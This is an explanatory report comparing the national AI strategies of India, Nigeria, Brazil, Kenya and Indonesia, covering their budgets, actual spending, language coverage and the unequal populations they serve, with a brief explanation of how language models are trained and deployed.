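# National AI strategies in India, Nigeria, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia, and the unequal populations they serve

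## What do the five strategies promise, and to whom?

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals, programmes and often budgets for artificial intelligence, but rarely has the force of law. Canada published the first in 2017, and dozens of governments followed, including those of India, Nigeria, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia. These five countries have more than a quarter of the world's people. Their governments promise broadly the same things: models that handle local languages, control over national data, and better services for the poor.

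All five countries also have unequal populations, meaning that AI works much better for some groups than for others because of differences in language, income, literacy, disability or internet access. A chatbot that works well for an English-speaking lawyer in Lagos may be nearly useless to a Kanuri-speaking farmer in Borno, and a national average does not show that difference.

The strategies might address this by changing model behaviour, meaning the languages an AI model handles, its accuracy, what it refuses, and the facts and values it expresses to users. Or they might work mainly as industrial policy, which is state action to build up chosen industries, for example through subsidies, tax relief, public purchasing or infrastructure. Industrial policy can be worthwhile, but buying several thousand chips does not by itself improve a model's answers in Kanuri.

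### The five plans

India's plan is really a spending programme. The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 for five years, under the slogan "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India", and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology runs it. Its parts include shared computing power, a platform for datasets, home-grown large models, training, finance for start-ups and work on safety. (An older strategy paper, from the government think tank NITI Aayog, dates from 2018.)

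Brazil's government presented the Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA) in July 2024 and issued a final version in June 2025. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation leads the plan. Its aims include advanced language models in Portuguese and a supercomputer among the five most powerful in the world.

Nigeria took longer to produce its strategy. According to *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, officials began with a four-day drafting workshop in April 2024, took comments until January 2025 and published in September 2025. Kenya's ministry published in March 2025, after town halls, interviews and an online survey. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) acknowledges support from the German, British and Canadian governments' development bodies and the European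 Union.

Indonesia has a long-range AI strategy for 2020 to 2045, known by its Indonesian abbreviation Stranas KA, and a medium-term roadmap for carrying it out. The OECD's database lists the strategy under *AI initiatives from Indonesia*. The communications ministry set out the roadmap in a 2025 white paper, and the government now wants to issue the roadmap as a presidential regulation, which binds the executive but ranks below a statute.

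| Plan | Date | Lead body | Period | Legal status | Stated aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Five years from approval | Cabinet-approved programme, not a statute | Computing power, datasets, home-grown models, skills, start-ups, safe AI |
| Brazil: PBIA | July 2024; final version June 2025 | Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation | 2024–2028 | Government plan, not a statute | Portuguese-language models, a supercomputer, training, better public services |
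| Kenya: AI Strategy | March 2025 | Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy | 2025–2030 | Policy document; a national AI policy is still to follow | Become Africa's leading hub for AI models; inclusion |
| Nigeria: National AI Strategy | September 2025 | Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy | 2025–2029 | Policy document, not a statute | Growth, social inclusion, technological leadership |
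| Indonesia: Stranas KA | 2020 | Agency for the Assessment and Application of Technology | 2020–2045 | Policy document, not a statute | Health, education, food security, reform of the bureaucracy, smart cities |
| Indonesia: National AI Roadmap | White paper 2025; draft regulation 2026 | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | 2026–2029 | Draft presidential regulation, apparently unsigned in mid-November 2026 | Growth, AI in the president's priority programmes, talent, infrastructure |

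In June 2026 Indonesia's communications ministry sent drafts of two presidential regulations, one on the AI roadmap and one on AI ethics, to the State Secretariat (Juwita, 2026, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*). On 27 July the ministry announced that drafting was complete (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting*). A day later the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, said that the ministries had finished their review and the regulations needed only the president's approval (MLex, 2026, *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork*).

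President Prabowo Subianto had probably not given that approval by mid-November, and nobody has reported a signature. At the end of October, the state news agency's *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (Antara News, 2026) still described the government as "formulating" both the roadmap and the ethics guidelines. The November evidence is weaker. *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026) quotes a senior member of parliament saying that Indonesia still has no AI rules of its own, but the member was arguing for a statute and might have said the same even if the president had signed a regulation.

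The OECD's entry *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) dates the roadmap from 2025 to 2029, and Nezar still called it a five-year plan in September 2026, according to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026). The draft regulation covers only four years, from 2026 to 2029, most likely because the first year passed while it waited for a signature. Nezar said the plan was short because a ten-year policy could not keep up with the technology, and losing a year to delay would somewhat undermine that aim.

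The signature may matter less than the attention to it suggests. Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026), based on a copy of the draft, describes a roadmap for ministries and regional governments to adopt AI. A companion draft makes government bodies report AI-related risks such as deepfakes and misuse of biometrics, so the duties fall on officials. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, lawyers at the Jakarta firm Anggraeni and Partners, read the draft as a single legal basis for AI in place of scattered references to general laws. A parliamentary research note, DPR's *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia* (2026), cites a director-general at the ministry for the more modest view that the roadmap serves to align existing rules across sectors. On either reading, a foreign company that makes a chatbot would have little to change immediately after the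 signing.

### Language, data and the poor

Brazil's promise on language is the most concrete of the five, since the government specifies language models in Portuguese, built from national data that reflect the country's cultural and linguistic diversity. The Government of Kenya promises "cutting-edge localised AI models" and wants to lead the continent in making them. In India, the IndiaAI Mission pays for home-grown models, while a separate government programme, Bhashini, has offered machine translation between Indian languages since 2022.

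Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, announced a multilingual Nigerian model at the April 2024 workshop to draft the country's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)*. But the OECD's summary of the strategy lists three goals and five pillars, and none of them concerns language.

Indonesia's language agency, Badan Bahasa, says that weak digital infrastructure and the scarcity of regional languages in digital media hold back efforts to protect those languages. It already uses AI to translate between them and Indonesian. This work is useful, but an agency that aims to keep languages alive may choose different languages and texts from a company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about crop disease.

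The key phrase on data is "data sovereignty", which means a state's or community's control over how its data are stored, used and profited from. Kenya's government commits to "robust data sovereignty" alongside cybersecurity and ethical oversight. India plans a common platform for datasets, and Brazil wants national data to feed national models. Nezar said in November 2026 that a country can keep all its data at home and still lack full control if somebody else controls the model that processes them (Prayoga, 2026, *Wamen Nezar*). Nezar also warned of vendor lock-in, where switching supplier becomes too costly, and of a "kill switch", where a foreign supplier can turn the service off. This is a better argument than most official talk of sovereignty, because Nezar recognises that hosting a foreign model in a Jakarta data centre may not change what the model does.

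The promises to the poor are the vaguest. Kenya's government wants to make sure that "underserved communities are not left behind". Brazil's plan is subtitled "AI for the Good of All". Nigeria's government promises wider access to healthcare, education and financial services, but it also sets numerical targets. It aims to give AI-related skills to at least 70% of the workforce aged 16 to 35, half of them women, and to cut unemployment by five percentage points. These targets are bold for a country that, according to the same summary, spends about 0.2% of its national income on public research and development, against a world average of 2.2%.

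Indonesia's draft is more specific about uses. According to Reuters, AI would help the president's $15 billion free-meals programme design menus for each region, monitor kitchen hygiene, forecast demand for food and spot irregularities. The hygiene checks and the search for irregularities have obvious appeal, since tens of thousands of children suffered food poisoning in 2025 and the programme's head was fired and arrested in June 2026. Fitrianggraeni and Putri also describe a fast track for predicting food prices, screening for tuberculosis and detecting hoaxes. None of this requires a poor family to use an AI model. Officials would use it, and the family might get a safer lunch. Such systems may help a great deal, but they leave open whether a general-purpose chatbot would understand a question from the family.

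The economic aims are easier to find. The Indonesian draft estimates that AI could add 12%, or $366 billion, to national output by 2030. According to Fitrianggraeni and Putri, the government wants investors to include plans for local talent in every strategic investment. The roadmap also aims to train 100,000 people a year. According to GovInsider's *Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap*, 70% would be end-users of AI and 30% developers, and 30% of the developers would be specialists. That works out to 70,000 users and about 9,000 specialists a year. A separate target is 20 million AI-literate citizens by 2029.

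Derwin Suhartono, a professor of AI at Bina Nusantara University in Jakarta, told Reuters that Indonesia might remain a consumer of foreign AI products rather than become a maker of its own, and that execution so far was "all rhetoric". Nezar has said that the roadmap exists to prevent Indonesia from remaining a consumer. Wahyudi Djafar, one of the roadmap's drafters, said that Meta, IBM and Microsoft contributed to the text. It is reasonable to consult companies whose products people use, but these companies are unlikely to have argued for a smaller role for themselves.

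### The people on the other end

The five populations differ from one another, but the differences within each country are larger. The figures below come mostly from official sources: India's NITI Aayog, census and telecom survey; Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics and communications regulator; Brazil's statistics office, IBGE; Kenya's National Bureau of Statistics and AI strategy; and Indonesia's statistics office, BPS, and language agency. The counts of Nigerian and Kenyan languages come from Ethnologue, a reference catalogue. "Multidimensional" poverty means lacking several basics at once, such as schooling, nutrition and electricity.

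| Country | Poverty | Languages | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 15% multidimensionally poor (2019–21) | 121 with at least 10,000 speakers (2011) | 86% of households have access (early 2025) |
| Nigeria | 63% multidimensionally poor (2022) | More than 500 | About 50 broadband subscriptions per 100 people (late 2025) |
| Brazil | 23% below $6.85 a day (2024) | Portuguese and 295 Indigenous languages (2022) | 89% of people aged 10 and over (2024) |
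| Kenya | 40% below the national poverty line (2022) | More than 60 | 41% of people (March 2024) |
| Indonesia | 8% below the national poverty line (September 2025) | Indonesian and 718 regional languages | 73% of people (2024) |

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the countries, because each poverty figure uses a different measure and the internet column mixes households, subscriptions and people. Such measures can differ widely. In the Kenyan strategy, mobile penetration is 118% and internet penetration is 41%. The mobile figure exceeds 100% because it counts connections, and many Kenyans have more than one SIM card. Some of the data are also old. India's language count dates from the 2011 census, and the next full population count is not due until 2027.

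The gaps in poverty within countries are more informative. In Kenya's 2022 figures, the poverty rate was about 17% in Nairobi and 83% in Turkana, in the arid north-west. Nigeria's multidimensional poverty rate ranged from 27% in Ondo, in the south-west, to 91% in Sokoto, in the north-west. India's ranged from under 1% in Kerala to 34% in Bihar. These richer and poorer regions also differ in language. The main language is Hausa in Sokoto and Yoruba in Ondo, so a model that handles Yoruba well and Hausa badly would serve the poorer state badly.

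Literacy matters because most AI products are still designed for users who can read. In India's 2023–24 labour force survey, 87% of men and boys and 75% of women and girls were literate. In Nigeria's 2018 health survey, 71% of men and 53% of women aged 15 to 49 could read. Giving AI skills to 70% of young Nigerian workers, half of them women, would probably require either a lot of ordinary schooling or tools that work by voice. Brazil's overall rate was 93% in the 2022 census, but 85% among Indigenous people.

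The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, reported in 2025 that women in low- and middle-income countries were about 8% less likely than men to own a phone. In Brazil, women are slightly more likely than men to own one. India's family health survey of 2019–21 found that 54% of women had a phone that they themselves used, and that 57% of men but only 33% of women had ever used the internet. Access has improved in India since that survey, but the 86% in the table is a share of households, and a household counts as connected even if the husband takes its only smartphone to work.

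### How a language model gets its behaviour

To see what a government could change, it helps to know how a language model comes to behave as it does.

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers collect an enormous amount of writing and cut it into tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. The model itself consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then looks up which token really did come next and computes a penalty:

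penalty = −ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5, and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The software adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection.

Training lowers a model's average penalty over all tokens, which puts languages with little training text at a disadvantage. If one token in ten thousand is Hausa, Hausa has a weight of one in ten thousand in that average, so a model can score very well while writing Hausa badly. Specialists call Hausa a low-resource language because there is little digital text or recorded speech for training, however many people speak it. Javanese, with tens of millions of speakers, is another. This calculation somewhat overstates the disadvantage, because models carry over skills from one language to another, but it explains why the number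 of speakers is a poor guide to how well a model serves them.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They show it good answers to questions, or have people compare pairs of answers, and adjust the parameters to favour the better ones. Much of a model's tone and its tendency to refuse certain requests come from this stage. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, and anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose developer lets others download, run and adapt its parameters.

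Finally, someone deploys the model, usually by running it on servers and connecting it to an app. In each conversation, the app gives the model standing instructions that the user normally does not see. It may also give the model relevant documents, a technique the Government of Kenya defines in its glossary as retrieval-augmented generation. The model's parameters no longer change in ordinary use.

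This gives five places where someone can change what the user gets:

1. Training data. A government can record speech, digitise archives and publish text in neglected languages. It cannot easily make a foreign developer use them.
2. Trained parameters. A ministry can pay for a new model or for fine-tuning an existing one. Only those who hold the parameters can do this, so a closed foreign model is out of reach without its owner's help.
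3. Standing instructions. Whoever builds the app writes these. A health ministry with its own chatbot can tell the model to follow national treatment guidelines and answer in Swahili, at almost no cost.
4. Output filters. Separate software checks an answer before the user sees it and blocks or replaces it. A legal order to suppress some kind of content can take effect here without any retraining.
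5. Availability of the product. A government can ban an app, subsidise it, require it to work for blind users or put it on a cheap phone line. The model stays the same, but the set of people it reaches does not.

The changes near the top of this list matter most for language, but they take more resources than those near the bottom. Instructions can't make a model fluent in a language that barely appeared in its training data, and filters can only remove answers. A government can therefore have the power to block a foreign model overnight and still be unable to make it produce decent Kanuri.

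### What would count as evidence

Governments can try to shape how AI models behave by building models, supplying data or making law. In each case, the evidence that a strategy has done so would be a measurable change in what users receive. Hausa speakers might get more correct answers to the same set of health questions, a service might start to accept spoken Tamil, or a chatbot might stop refusing a legitimate question about land rights. Having more chips, data centres, start-ups and trained engineers would show that the strategy worked as industrial policy, but not that it changed model behaviour.

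A before-and-after comparison is not enough, because foreign models keep improving whatever Abuja or Brasília does. Suppose a model's score on a Hausa test rises from 50% to 65% in the year after Nigeria releases a Hausa dataset. That looks like a success for the dataset. But suppose that a similar language with no new dataset rises from 48% to 60% on an equivalent test over the same year. The better estimate of the dataset's effect is then the difference between the two gains:

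(65 − 50) − (60 − 48) = 3 percentage points

Three points may still be worth the money, but that is far less than fifteen. Few governments will collect evidence this clean, so one often has to rely on weaker evidence, such as a developer's statement that it trained on a particular national dataset.

Time and use both make the line between the answers less sharp than it looks. Engineers trained in 2026 may build a good Yoruba model in 2030, so a strategy that has changed only capacity so far has not necessarily failed. Supporters of these plans can fairly ask for patience, though they deserve less of it if a test of the promise is always five years away. Use matters because a state-backed model, built at home with public money, computing or sponsorship, can beat every foreign rival in a local language and still change very little if most people go on using ChatGPT. Test scores can show that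 the government built a different model, but judging whether it changed what people receive also requires knowing how many of them use it, in which languages, and whether any of them live in Turkana or Sokoto.

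## Where does the money go?

India and Brazil have published detailed budgets for their plans. Both give most of the money to computing and businesses, about 63% in India and 81% in Brazil. Datasets and governance together get about 2% in India and 1% in Brazil.

These are plans. A government may announce a sum, commit it through a vote in the legislature or a signed contract, and then spend it. The gaps between these stages can be very large. By the end of 2025, almost two years into its AI mission, India's government had spent less than 3% of what it had announced.

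### India and Brazil on paper

India's Cabinet approved 10,371.92 crore rupees for the IndiaAI Mission over five years (about $1.25 billion at the time; a crore is ten million). *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to the upper house of parliament from the electronics ministry (MeitY), divides the total among seven programmes and an allowance for overheads. Brazil's plan has 54 actions, and the government has published a planned amount for each.

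| Purpose | India (crore rupees) | Share | Brazil (R$ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, data centres and cloud | 4,563 | 44.0% | 6,842 | 30.3% |
| Business support | 1,943 | 18.7% | 11,460 | 50.8% |
| Models | 1,971 | 19.0% | 1,100 | 4.9% |
| Datasets and data management | 200 | 1.9% | 113 | 0.5% |
| Skills | 883 | 8.5% | 1,148 | 5.1% |
| Public services and applied projects | 689 | 6.6% | 645 | 2.9% |
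| Governance and safety | 20 | 0.2% | 102 | 0.4% |
| Other research | – | – | 1,166 | 5.2% |
| Overheads | 103 | 1.0% | – | – |
| Total | 10,372 | 100% | 22,576 | 100% |

The Brazilian groupings involve some judgement. Computing here includes the R$1 billion "sovereign cloud", which the government lists under public services, and the R$2.3 billion for national data centres, which it lists under business innovation.

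India's budget line for AI models was first called "Innovation Centre". A later breakdown from the Parliament of India lists the same amount under "foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. The amount is large, and its share of India's total AI budget is almost four times the equivalent share in Brazil.

The largest line in Brazil's plan allocates R$9.1 billion to AI for Nova Indústria Brasil, the government's industrial programme. That is 40% of the plan, whose 54 lines add up to R$22.6 billion, close to the advertised R$23 billion. It is about eight times the R$1.1 billion for Portuguese-language models and about ninety times the R$101.5 million for all five governance actions.

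That comparison probably overstates the tilt towards industry, because the money is of different kinds. In Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), an evaluation by a Senate committee, senators describe the plan's funding as a mix of budget money, public and private credit, and contributions from companies and partner institutions. The government marks about R$5.8 billion as grants from the national science and technology fund, which recipients do not have to repay. The Nova Indústria line gets none of these grants, so much of the R$9.1 billion may be loans or companies' own spending. Portuguese models get R$500 million of the grants, or nearly 9%, and a new supercomputer gets R$1.8 billion, or 31%. Counting only these grants, Brazil's plan looks less like a subsidy to manufacturers and more like a subsidy to computing. (The government was still reviewing the grants for most of the public-service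 lines.)

The tiny shares for governance don't prove neglect, because rules cost less than supercomputers. Brazil budgeted R$500,000 for guides to responsible AI, and guides don't need much more. But India's ₹20.46 crore, about $2.5 million over five years, has to cover a safety institute, testing tools and research. The government spent more than three times as much, ₹65 crore, on a six-day AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*. The safety budget supports eight research projects, including one to reduce bias in healthcare systems and another to build an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms with public participation. These projects are among the few parts of the mission that directly address how AI systems treat different groups.

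### What India has actually spent

An Indian parliamentary committee published the mission's accounts in March 2026. India's financial year runs from April to March, and the finance ministry revises each budget partway through the year.

| Financial year | Budget (crore rupees) | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | 257 (to 31 December 2025) |
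| 2026–27 | 1,000 | – | – |

The mission had spent 276 crore by the end of 2025, or 2.7% of the announced sum, with more than a third of its five years gone. The committee asked the ministry to explain the low spending. According to veda.ng, a personal website that compiles parliamentary answers and press reports, the mission's implementing agency had received 401 crore by 9 February 2026, though it may not have spent all of it.

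If the ministry spends all of its revised 2025–26 budget and its 2026–27 budget, it will have spent about 1,820 crore rupees after three of the five years, or 18% of the announced 10,372 crore. To reach the full sum, it would need to spend almost 4,300 crore in each of the last two years, more than four times the current annual budget. This seems unlikely, so it is safer to treat the announced sum as a ceiling.

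The Indian government's programme to build a semiconductor industry has ₹8,000 crore for 2026–27, eight times the AI mission's budget, according to PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi institute that analyses legislation and budgets. The same budget gave the AI mission half of what it was allocated at the start of the previous year, although the finance minister's budget speech mentioned AI 11 times. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) notes that every mention concerned everyday uses in areas such as farming, education and accessibility.

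Spending has been slow partly because the mission is designed mostly to subsidise chip rental rather than buy chips, so the government pays only when someone uses a chip. The government invites private cloud companies to bid, publishes the lowest price for each type of chip, and lets approved start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies rent them. It pays about 40% of the bill and the user pays the rest, according to press reports that veda.ng cites.

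The best-documented case is Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up building models for Indian languages. Sarvam reportedly needed 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, at a cost of 247 crore rupees, and the government agreed to cover 99 crore. The total cost works out at roughly 137 rupees per chip per hour, close to the published monthly rate of 134, so the reported figures are plausible. The government's support is debt that may convert into a 1–2% stake in the company.

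By February 2026 the ministry had signed up more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run models, according to its announcement in NewKerala's *India AI Mission Builds Foundation with 38K GPUs, Indigenous Models* (2026). The target was 10,000. But the 38,000 figure counts chips that cloud companies have offered to rent out. An official letter, reported by The Economic Times (again via veda.ng), covered 33,099 of these chips. The mission had assigned 12,638 of them to users, who were running 7,418, or 22% of the 33,099.

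Much of the support also goes to a few recipients. Sachdeva, in *From Proposals to Products*, puts the award to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, at between ₹900 and ₹989 crore, equivalent to about half of the mission's budget for models. Building one large model well may be better than building ten poor ones, but the result then depends heavily on one group.

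### Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia

Kenya's Sh152 billion is an estimate of what its strategy would cost, not a budget. Njaaga (2026), in *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*, converts it to about $1.18 billion and reports that the government has yet to fully resolve how to pay. Njaaga does not say how much is already funded. Kenya would need almost as much money as India announced, for a population about one twenty-fifth the size.

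Foreign money might fill some of the gap. The United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI projects in Africa in November 2025, but Kenya's plan alone would cost more than that. Michael Michie, who runs the technology company EverseTech, told Njaaga that Kenya most needs help with computing, cloud capacity and using AI in public services. He also wanted any deal to build local capability and spread economic benefits. He distinguished adopting AI from industrialising with it, and said "we want industrialisation."

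Nigeria's headline figure is $1.85 billion, from a review that the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR, 2026) published two years after the April 2024 drafting workshop. The review calls the sum both "investment" and "commitments". More than $1.6 billion of it is for data centres, including projects by the mobile operator MTN and the American company Equinix, and more than $270 million is venture capital. The money is therefore overwhelmingly business investment, and some of it may never happen.

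The Nigerian public sums in the review are much smaller. They include 12 billion naira for research clusters, or about $8 million at the exchange rate implied elsewhere in the review, and a start-up fund with Google worth 100 million naira, or about $70,000. The European Union has pledged $48 million. These figures do not show how much money Nigeria's National Assembly has approved for the strategy as a whole.

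The figures connected with Indonesia's roadmap also don't show how much the country allocates to models, skills or governance. One is a growth forecast, not a budget, and the other is for a free-meals programme that would exist without any AI.

### Counting what the governments have delivered

By November 2025, 25 of the 54 actions in Brazil's AI plan had produced results and another 15 had begun, according to *PBIA Working Group Launches Action Monitoring Dashboard* (2025), from the science ministry (MCTI). The other 14 had not started. The participating agencies reported their own progress, and the ministry defines a result generously. Its two examples are an upgrade to the Santos Dumont supercomputer and a call for proposals for national research institutes, which only invites researchers to apply. The ministry also counts a R$500,000 set of guides and a R$9.1 billion industrial programme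 as one action each.

The Senate committee was less impressed. It judged the plan and an earlier strategy from 2021 together against nine criteria, using official documents and public hearings. It found that the policy partly met eight and fell short on the ninth, risk management. The criticism was probably not just partisan. The rapporteur, Marcos Pontes, was science minister in the previous government, but the committee also criticized the 2021 strategy, which his own ministry had issued.

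Brazil's Senado Federal found no public table of how much the government had authorised and spent on the policy each year, and no dashboard linking spending to results. It also found that the policy lacks baseline measurements from before it began, and indicators broken down by region, gender, colour, schooling and income. The government could therefore complete all 54 actions and still not know whether poor people in the north had gained anything.

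On 20 August 2026 the government announced a R$2.2 billion package within the existing R$23 billion plan. Lusa's *Brazil* (2026) reports that about R$1 billion is for the supercomputer, which should start work in late 2027 and perform 7.2 quintillion calculations a second. The plan had set aside R$1.8 billion for a machine among the world's top five, but the government now expects one in the top ten. A further R$1.28 billion over five years is for a computing centre in Rio de Janeiro with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. The package moves some of the plan closer to delivery and probably adds little to its total.

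President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said he chose Rio Grande do Norte, in the poorer north-east, for the supercomputer because of regional inequality. The site may bring jobs and expertise to the state. But researchers in São Paulo can use the machine over a network as easily as those nearby, so its location does not determine who benefits from the computing.

India's delivery figures are also mostly counts. According to PIB, the government's press office, the national platform, AIKosh, held 7,541 datasets and 273 models by February 2026, and the mission had chosen 12 groups from more than 500 proposals to build new models. Three of the groups had launched models by then, though that doesn't show how well the models perform. Sachdeva found little public data on whether anyone was using these models through AIKosh.

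Nigeria's review reports that AI training has reached more than 700,000 people. Of these, 350,000 came through Microsoft and 135,000 through 3MTT, a government scheme that also teaches cybersecurity and general software engineering and aims to train three million people. "Reached" may cover anything from a short online course to months of teaching. NCAIR also reports some outcomes, which are more informative than enrolments, including more than 15,000 graduates linked to jobs.

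Tijani, Nigeria's communications minister, writes that the strategy did not cause every activity in the review, and Olubayo Adekanmbi's preface disclaims "direct causality". Readers might easily miss this because the review's subtitle is "A Compilation of Ecosystem Impact". Adekanmbi also runs Data Science Nigeria, whose courses account for tens of thousands of the trainees.

### What the documents can show

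Because spending data are so poor, researchers often code the text of the strategies instead, which means reading each document and recording which themes appear in it. Unlike the accounts, the strategies are public and broadly comparable.

The largest recent study is Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). They found 95 countries with national strategies, dropped those without an accessible English text, and coded 74 national and three regional documents. They marked each theme as present or absent and kept the passage that justified the decision. Support for research appears in 71 of the 74 national strategies, ethical use of AI in 68, and building national capacity in 61. Human rights appear as a goal in only 23, and the principle of diversity and inclusion in fewer than 35.

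These results fit the budgets reasonably well, but the method can't measure emphasis, because a strategy with one sentence on inclusion gets the same 1 as a strategy with a funded programme. Almost every government promises ethical AI, so we learn little about Kenya from finding that promise in its strategy. Governments also copy from one another and from regional bodies, and Faveri and Bhasin found that African strategies follow the African Union's priorities especially closely.

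Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, looked more closely at Africa, reading 35 speeches and public statements from ten countries and the African Union, along with strategies from 13 countries and the Union. They rated each strategy on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and depth of institutional detail. Every strategy scored "high" on development, but safety ratings ranged from "low" in Senegal and Egypt to "high" in Nigeria and Morocco, with Kenya just below. Kenya's strategy covers job losses and the power of large platforms, and Nigeria's includes a formal framework for assessing risks. But few governments paid sustained attention to longer-term dangers such as the concentration of power.

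Ratings like these depend a lot on judgement. Iluobe and Selvan rate Nigeria's strategy above Kenya's on safety in their table, but place Nigeria in an intermediate group behind Kenya in their discussion, perhaps because they rated Nigeria's speeches only "medium" on safety. They also warn that strategies contain goals that governments can't achieve soon.

A third study, *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025), examines whether the goals in strategies match the tools for achieving them. It finds that governments often fund economic goals but fail to back ethical goals with suitable rules. This is plausible given the budgets above, but the study is weak evidence because it gives its sample size only as "15-20" strategies.

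All of this work measures intentions better than outcomes, because officials write a strategy before anyone carries it out. A strategy can mention rural women without committing any money to them. A coder would give the IndiaAI Mission the same marks whether the ministry spent ₹276 crore or the full ₹10,372 crore. Kenya's strategy may also partly reflect the intentions of the foreign donors who helped develop it. Budgets are better evidence of priorities, because a rupee spent on chips can't be spent on datasets, and actual spending is better evidence than budgets.

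### Are computing and skills preconditions for inclusion?

Supporters of these budgets can reasonably argue that spending heavily on computing doesn't mean neglecting the poor. Training a model in Hausa or Maithili requires chips and people who know how to use them. Recording speech and auditing models also cost much less than training large models, so even a government that cared only about inclusion might spend most of its money on computing. India's computing subsidy directly helps developers of Indian-language models, such as Sarvam. The mission's targets for 2025–26 also included gathering and labelling data in 12 languages.

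Chips and engineers are necessary, but they may also be put to other uses or left unused. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) calls the gap between having such resources and using them the "conversion problem". It reviews 72 works and compares the United States, China and France, which are much richer than most of the five countries here. If conversion is difficult there, it is unlikely to be easier in Kenya.

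In India, the number of chips may not be the main constraint. Users were running only 22% of the chips mentioned in the letter to cloud companies. Sachdeva reports that 43 of the proposals for large language models each needed more than 2,000 GPUs, or at least 86,000 in total, far more than the mission has signed up. If both figures are right, chips sat idle while developers wanted them. Slow approvals, narrow eligibility or users' inability to pay their 60% share could each explain this, and buying more chips would not fix any of these problems.

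India's older programme to put government services online has made real progress through multilingual features and local service centres, according to an evaluation that the ministry summarised for the Parliament of India. The evaluation also found that people with disabilities and rural users "have not benefited equally in all contexts". Years of investment alone did not remove this inequality. Weak connections, poor digital skills and gaps in local-language services all contributed to it.

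Governments could collect better evidence for the supporters' case fairly cheaply. They could publish the share of subsidised chip-hours that went to local-language models or services for poor people. They could follow trainees for two or three years and report the results by sex, region and income. They could also repeat the earlier comparison between similar languages, this time testing computing support instead of a new dataset. If the supported languages improved clearly more than the others, there would be a strong case for funding computing first.

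Brazil's senators similarly recommended public indicators broken down by region and population group. They also called for controlled experiments or other methods that can separate a policy's effect from other changes. The new supercomputer will not start operating until late 2027, so the government still has time before then to measure what people in different regions get from AI.

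## Which languages do the strategies cover, and who is left out?

No government could build AI for all the hundreds of languages in Indonesia or Nigeria. The five governments have mostly concentrated on the largest languages, or on a national language that most people learn at school. This nominally covers most people, but it misses those who speak a smaller language and don't know the national one well. These people are probably poorer and less educated than average.

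| Country | Main languages in the government's AI plans or tools | Examples outside them |
|---|---|---|
| India | The 22 languages in the constitution's Eighth Schedule, through the Bhashini translation programme | Bhili, Gondi |
| Nigeria | Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Nigerian-accented English, Pidgin | Fulfulde, Kanuri, Tiv |
| Brazil | Portuguese | Tikuna, Guarani Kaiowá |
| Kenya | "Local languages" | Depends on which ones developers choose |
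| Indonesia | Indonesian, plus some regional languages through the language agency | Most of the 718 regional languages |

Reports differ on which languages Nigeria's AI model covers. TechCabal's *Nigeria pushes indigenous languages into AI with homegrown LLM* (2025) quotes Tijani, the communications minister, promising a model for "about five of our languages". ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria bets on AI to preserve indigenous languages* lists Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Tiv among them, plus accented English. According to TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people*, thousands of Nigerians recorded speech for the model, N-ATLaS, in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Efik, Ibibio and Pidgin. But by the time of that report, the developer, a Lagos start-up called Awarri, had released only Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, accented English and Pidgin. That left out Tiv, which had been promised, and Efik and Ibibio,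 whose speakers had already recorded speech. Kanuri is not on any of these lists.

Brazil's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024) aimed to produce a robust Portuguese language model within 12 months, and its budget line for language models also pays for curated national data. The government wants that data to reflect linguistic diversity, but this may just mean regional varieties of Portuguese. Fewer than half a million people spoke an Indigenous language at home in the 2022 census, and the largest such language, Tikuna, had about 50,000 speakers. The plan also sets aside R$200,000 for a chatbot that answers Brazilians abroad in any language, so they may get help in foreign languages before Tikuna speakers in Amazonas get any in Tikuna.

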